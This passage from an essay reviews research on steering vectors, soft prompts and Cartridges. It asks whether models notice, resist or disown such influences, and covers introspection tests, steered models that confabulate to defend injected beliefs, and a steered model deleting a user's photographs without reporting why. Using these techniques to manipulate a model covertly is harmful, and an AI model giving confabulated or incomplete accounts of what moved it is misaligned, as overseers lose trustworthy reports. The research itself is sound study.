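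Even a perfect translation of vectors into text might not reveal a reason. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks to predict coin tosses when any bias was equally likely. They then looked for prompts that would prepare the networks for a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads. The best possible predictor for that coin always gives heads a probability of 0.2. No series of six real tosses could make a network predict this well. After one head in six tosses, an ideal observer gives heads a probability of (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.25, and its prediction keeps shifting as new tosses arrive. But a soft prompt of six vectors produced the best possible performance. It made the network behave as if it already knew the coin's bias, with more certainty than six tosses could justify.

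Genewein and colleagues also found soft prompts that made untrained transformers predict well. An untrained network hasn't learned to weigh evidence, so these soft prompts can't have worked by giving it evidence. An input can therefore enter a model the way a prompt does without engaging the model's reasons.

### Whether a trained edit can carry a particular reason

A soft prompt trained on a task conveys no particular reason, but developers can also train one on a document. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) did this with a form of prefix tuning. When a model reads a document, it stores keys and values for every token, which takes a lot of memory. The researchers replaced these with a much smaller trained set, which they call a Cartridge.

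The researchers first trained the Cartridge to predict the document's next token. The model could then recite the document perfectly but was bad at answering other questions. Next, they had the model write conversations about parts of the document and trained the Cartridge to reproduce the probabilities the model gave when the relevant part was in its context. The resulting Cartridges performed as well as the full text on difficult benchmarks while using about 39 times less memory.

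One Cartridge held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The book was too long for the model to read at once. The model translated Kalamang into English better with the Cartridge than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in its prompt. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents.

A Cartridge is a much better candidate for carrying reasons than an ordinary steering vector. The stored user facts in Jumle's experiments, such as a dog's name, were mostly useless as fixed vectors, whereas a Cartridge lets a model use detailed information to answer questions its makers hadn't prepared. If someone trained one on the brother's bank statements, the model could probably work out how much he had repaid and base its advice on that. A Cartridge trained on forged statements would mislead the model much as a lie would.

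A consideration should affect an answer only where it is relevant. Someone who has just read a company's accounts doesn't cite them when asked about Saturn. But Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, found that Cartridges interfered with unrelated questions more than the full documents did. Some answers included invented quotations from the document. Mixing a small share of general questions into the training greatly reduced the problem, as did a program that removes the Cartridge when a question is unrelated to it. So the interference seems to come from what the Cartridges were trained on, not from their being internal edits.

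A stricter test would tell the model that the bank statements were forged and see whether it withdrew its advice.

Shih and colleagues' edits to a written state are a simpler example of an internal edit that works like a premise, since their models usually applied the next move to the altered state. In one check, they inserted a state from another run, where a different move had followed it. In one version of the task, the model applied the current move 80% of the time and followed the other run 20% of the time. It was therefore computing from the inserted state, not just repeating what had come after it.

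An ordinary steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time on the same task, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that the direct edit used. In separate tests with words, Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the vectors partly kept pushing towards the old ones. A vector that conveyed a reason for an answer should have pushed towards that answer's new label.

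Whether an influence gives a model a reason is therefore a separate question from whether it is text. In the table, soft prompts and Cartridges count as internal edits because they contain no text, even though later tokens attend to them as they would to a prompt.

| Channel | Gives the model a reason | Gives the model no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Bank statements showing that a borrower repaid two loans | For the belief that Kantianism is true, the instruction "answer as a Kantian"; for any belief about the borrower, a passage about the town library |
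| Internal edit | Probably a Cartridge trained on a document (Eyuboglu and colleagues), though its response to news of a forgery is the stricter test; in a narrow task, an edited state that the model computes from (Shih and colleagues) | The Kantian steering vector (Xu and Sun); a soft prompt that makes an untrained network predict coin tosses (Genewein and colleagues) |

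## Whether a model can notice, resist or disown the influence

If a user writes "he repaid both loans" in a prompt, the sentence stays in the context. The model can quote it, ask to see the bank statements, or decline to rely on it. A steering vector leaves no sentence to quote or dispute, so a model would need some other way to notice, resist or disown its influence.

Noticing an influence, resisting it and rejecting it for a reason are three different abilities. A model notices an influence if it reports the influence because the influence is there. It resists if the influence changes its answer less than it otherwise would. It rejects the influence for a reason if it sets the influence aside because of something that counts against it. The woman with the drugged tea might be so suspicious by temperament that the drug hardly affects her, though she never notices it. She rejects the drug's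 effect for a reason only if, for example, she goes back to the bank statements and changes her mind because of what they show.

### Whether models notice injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice a vector added to their activations. Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "dust" by contrasting the request "Tell me about dust" with the same request for other words. In a prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector in only some trials. An answer succeeded only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition stops a model from succeeding by reading its own steered output.

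At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 answers out of 50 suggested that it had noticed.

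Lindsey also tested whether a model can disown words inserted into its response. The model read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with a random word such as "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented an explanation for it. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect, and adding the matching vector after the inserted word didn't make the model more likely to accept it.

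So the model's denial depends partly on its earlier activations, and someone who can edit those can turn the denial into an endorsement. The model usually recognised the planted text as foreign when it was planted without the vector, but adding the vector removed the means of recognising it.

### What models detect when they detect something

Other researchers have since found similar effects in open models. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on two very large models with 821 concepts (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026). Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B responsible for the effect (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues steered a Qwen model only during the first exchange of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about it (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). The figures in *Latent Introspection*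 are average probabilities of "yes", while the others are shares of answers.

| Study | Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, naming it correctly | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 54%, depending on the layer | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32%, depending on the layer | 0% |
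| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | The same, with a direction for refusal removed | 64% | 7% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same, after reading a text on how models might introspect | 39.9% | 0.8% |

Models may therefore detect more than their answers show. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found early features that respond to an injection and suppress later features that would otherwise push the answer towards "no". They suspect that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having internal states. In the Qwen model, the signal was strongest a few layers before the last one and then faded.

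Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen3-235B and Llama detect an anomaly without detecting its content. Qwen3-235B named the right concept in at most 14% of trials, and 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct names mostly to the steering itself, which makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found better identification when the Qwen model chose from a list of nine concepts. It almost always identified "programming" and did well on several others, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". A model that can't tell what an influence pushes it towards is poorly placed to find reasons against it.

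Some of the reports are also weaker evidence of detection than they seem. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed, the steered model reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported an injection in itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some real detection remains.

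Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they left the activations alone and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama still mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The models may have been reacting to anything unusual, whether it came from the prompt or from a change to their activations. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success on Lindsey's test doesn't establish introspection, not that models lack it. Detecting unusual states could still be useful to a model, but it wouldn't let the model recognize that a state came from a vector and discount it for that reason.

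### Influences that change behaviour and go unreported

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that none of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights could detect edits to their activations. In the largest set of tests, on two of the models, their reports ranked an altered run above an unaltered one 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The edits scaled, erased or replaced activations rather than injecting named concepts, so this isn't a direct replication of Lindsey's experiment. But the activations did contain information about the edits, because a simple classifier reading them could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other. In one set of tests, the first of these models always answered that nothing had changed, yet its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 after an edit and 0.86 without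 one.

A later experiment used a vector with a recognisable meaning and a large effect. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered three models with a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Whether a steered model feels anything is a separate question. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and 16% to 29% with a sadness vector. When asked afterwards what had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Keeping the vector in place during the question hardly helped. At about the strength that earlier researchers had used, no model named pain more than 1.9% of the time.

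The smaller models learned to report the state perfectly on new tasks after a little training, so their design doesn't prevent it. Ferrara's results may be so much worse than Lindsey's and Lederman and Mahowald's because the models were much smaller and the questions were different. A vector can determine what a model does without affecting what the model says about itself, and the experiments suggest that whether a model notices the influence depends heavily on the model, its training and the wording of the question.

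### Recovering while the vector is still in place

A model might resist steering even if it can't report being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday things while steering every token towards an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering continued.

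When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 internal features that respond differently to answers that fit the question and answers that don't. Setting these features to zero cut the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while setting random features to zero didn't reduce recoveries.

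Reading an off-topic answer is enough to make the model restart, so the restarts don't show that it detected the vector and resisted it. McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of these off-topic answers to an unsteered copy, as if it had written them itself. The unsteered copy restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. Its corrections succeeded in about 95% of cases, compared with about half for the steered model. The vector therefore makes restarts rarer and less successful.

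The model's improvement after the restart is harder to explain, since the vector is still being applied. A judge model scored the relevance of steered text at 8.7 when no on-topic text preceded it, and at 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5, so on-topic words in the context account for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, or from some internal process that counteracts the vector.

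This rejection may be for a reason in a thin sense, because being off the subject is a good reason to abandon an answer. But that reason concerns the text the model has written, and irrelevant text from any source could lead to the same rejection. To find out whether a model can reject an influence on its merits, we would need to steer it towards an answer that is relevant but wrong. Suppose a vector pushes a model to recommend the loan, and the prompt contains bank statements that show repayments in one run and defaults in another. A model that rejects the push for a reason should withdraw its recommendation when the statements show defaults and keep it when they show repayments. If it withdraws the recommendation equally often in both runs, it is reacting to something other than the evidence.

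*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) came close to such a test. Ou used steering to make six reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, mistake one subject for another in the user's request. When told to quote the request, they gave the wrong subject in 47 of 48 combinations of model and subject. Ou then added warnings to the prompt, some of which stated the true subject. In the four models whose final answers Ou could score, at most 4% of answers under any kind of warning dealt only with the true subject.

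The models did process the warnings. In one model, 29% of the warned chains of reasoning acknowledged the conflict but explained it away, for instance by supposing that the user had made a mistake and then corrected it. The others stated the wrong subject without explanation. Li and colleagues found the opposite in their 8-billion-weight models, where a few coin tosses were enough to override a steered belief, so how well a steered state survives correction depends a good deal on the vector and the task.

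### Training a model to notice

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) asked whether models would resist steering better if they could detect it reliably. They fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 concepts that hadn't appeared in training. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. No model reported an injection on unaltered inputs.

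They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. Every trained model gave the intended wrong answer more often than its untrained version did. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 in Gemma 2 9B, where the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

This doesn't mean that noticing an influence makes a model less able to resist it. Under strong steering, the untrained models often wrote gibberish, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning had also done general damage, since even without steering the trained Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training.

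More importantly, detecting the vector did not help the model answer correctly. Rivera and Africa think that detecting the vector and correcting the answer run on separate paths. As the injected vector passes through the later layers, the trained model turns it towards a common direction that produces the report, but nothing sends this information back to correct the answer. Training rewarded the model for reporting the vector, but never for answering correctly despite it. A model trained for both might do better, but nobody in these studies has tried it. The trained model also missed nearly all vectors that pointed in directions unlike those in its training, however large they were.

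### Whether steering will stop working on stronger models

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online forum post, argues that capable models will resist steering as people resist intrusive thoughts. Steering works only if it is strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it and weak enough that the model stays coherent. If that range shrinks as models improve, it will eventually disappear.

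The contributor tested this on Gemma 3 models of different sizes, using a steering vector meant to make them say that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer at some steering strengths, but the largest became incoherent before giving it. Other studies also suggest that larger models are harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues found that only their largest model recovered from steering at a substantial rate, and Ali and colleagues (2025) found that a common steering method became less effective in larger models.

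But several readers of the post objected that the contributor had tried only the simplest kind of vector, and the contributor agreed that specific false facts may be unusually hard to induce. One reader reported steering Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion weights by another method without seeing a clear limit. Heyman and Vandeputte's results support the readers' objection, because vectors that imitated a prompt more closely worked far better on the same model.

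Later experiments don't show a general trend towards resistance either. In Ou's tests, models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights alike almost never returned fully to the true subject, and the pain vector had a large effect on Qwen2.5-32B's choices. In Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiments, the 27-billion-weight model held on to its steered belief better than the smaller models did. All of these models are much smaller than the strongest ones now in use, so the prediction could still come true for those.

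Even if it does come true, steering can fail without the model rejecting it. A model that starts producing gibberish before it says "owl" hasn't rejected anything. The same is probably true of a model whose knowledge of falcons is spread over so many layers that a vector at one layer can't dislodge it, which the contributor suspects happened in the larger Gemma models.

### Whether models can say what moved them in a prompt

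A model can quote its prompt, but this doesn't mean that it can say which parts changed its answer, so the comparison so far may be wrong to assume that models do better with text. Ferrara concludes from a review of earlier work that models' written reasoning systematically misrepresents the causes of their behaviour. For example, if a prompt mentions that a professor favours one answer to a multiple-choice question, the model may switch to that answer and then defend it in writing without mentioning the professor.

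More surprisingly, the models in Singh and colleagues' experiment often attributed their unusual state to an injected thought, even though its cause was a plain sentence at the start of the prompt. Other effects of a prompt don't correspond to any sentence a model could cite. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their vaguest question about injections, adding a passage of meaningless filler raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 84%. A model asked to explain its answer would be very unlikely to mention the filler.

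So if an influence bypasses a model's reasons whenever the model fails to acknowledge it, many prompts bypass them too. That criterion seems too strict, since a model could give reasonable weight to the professor's opinion in the prompt without mentioning it. An unmentioned hint is more troubling when the written reasoning presents some other consideration as decisive, because refuting that consideration may not affect what actually caused the answer.

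Anyone who has the full transcript can find a hint in the text, point it out, and ask the model to answer again without it. This doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. A steering vector doesn't appear in the transcript, and Ou notes that a reader could catch the steered models only by comparing their answers with the original request. Text loses some of this advantage when a company hides its system prompt, or when the bias lies in the choice of examples and no single example looks wrong.

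Telling a model about the influence may also counteract prompts better than steering. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models often gave up a false belief when told to doubt what they had been taught, whereas Ou's steered models stayed on the wrong subject even after a direct warning that someone had tampered with them. These experiments used different models and different kinds of belief, so the contrast is only suggestive. A fairer test would use a misleading argument, an unobtrusive hint and a steering vector, each on its own, to produce the same wrong answer in one model. Researchers would first ask the model what had influenced it, then tell it what actually had, give it a reason to discount that influence, and check whether it returned to the answer it gives when uninfluenced.
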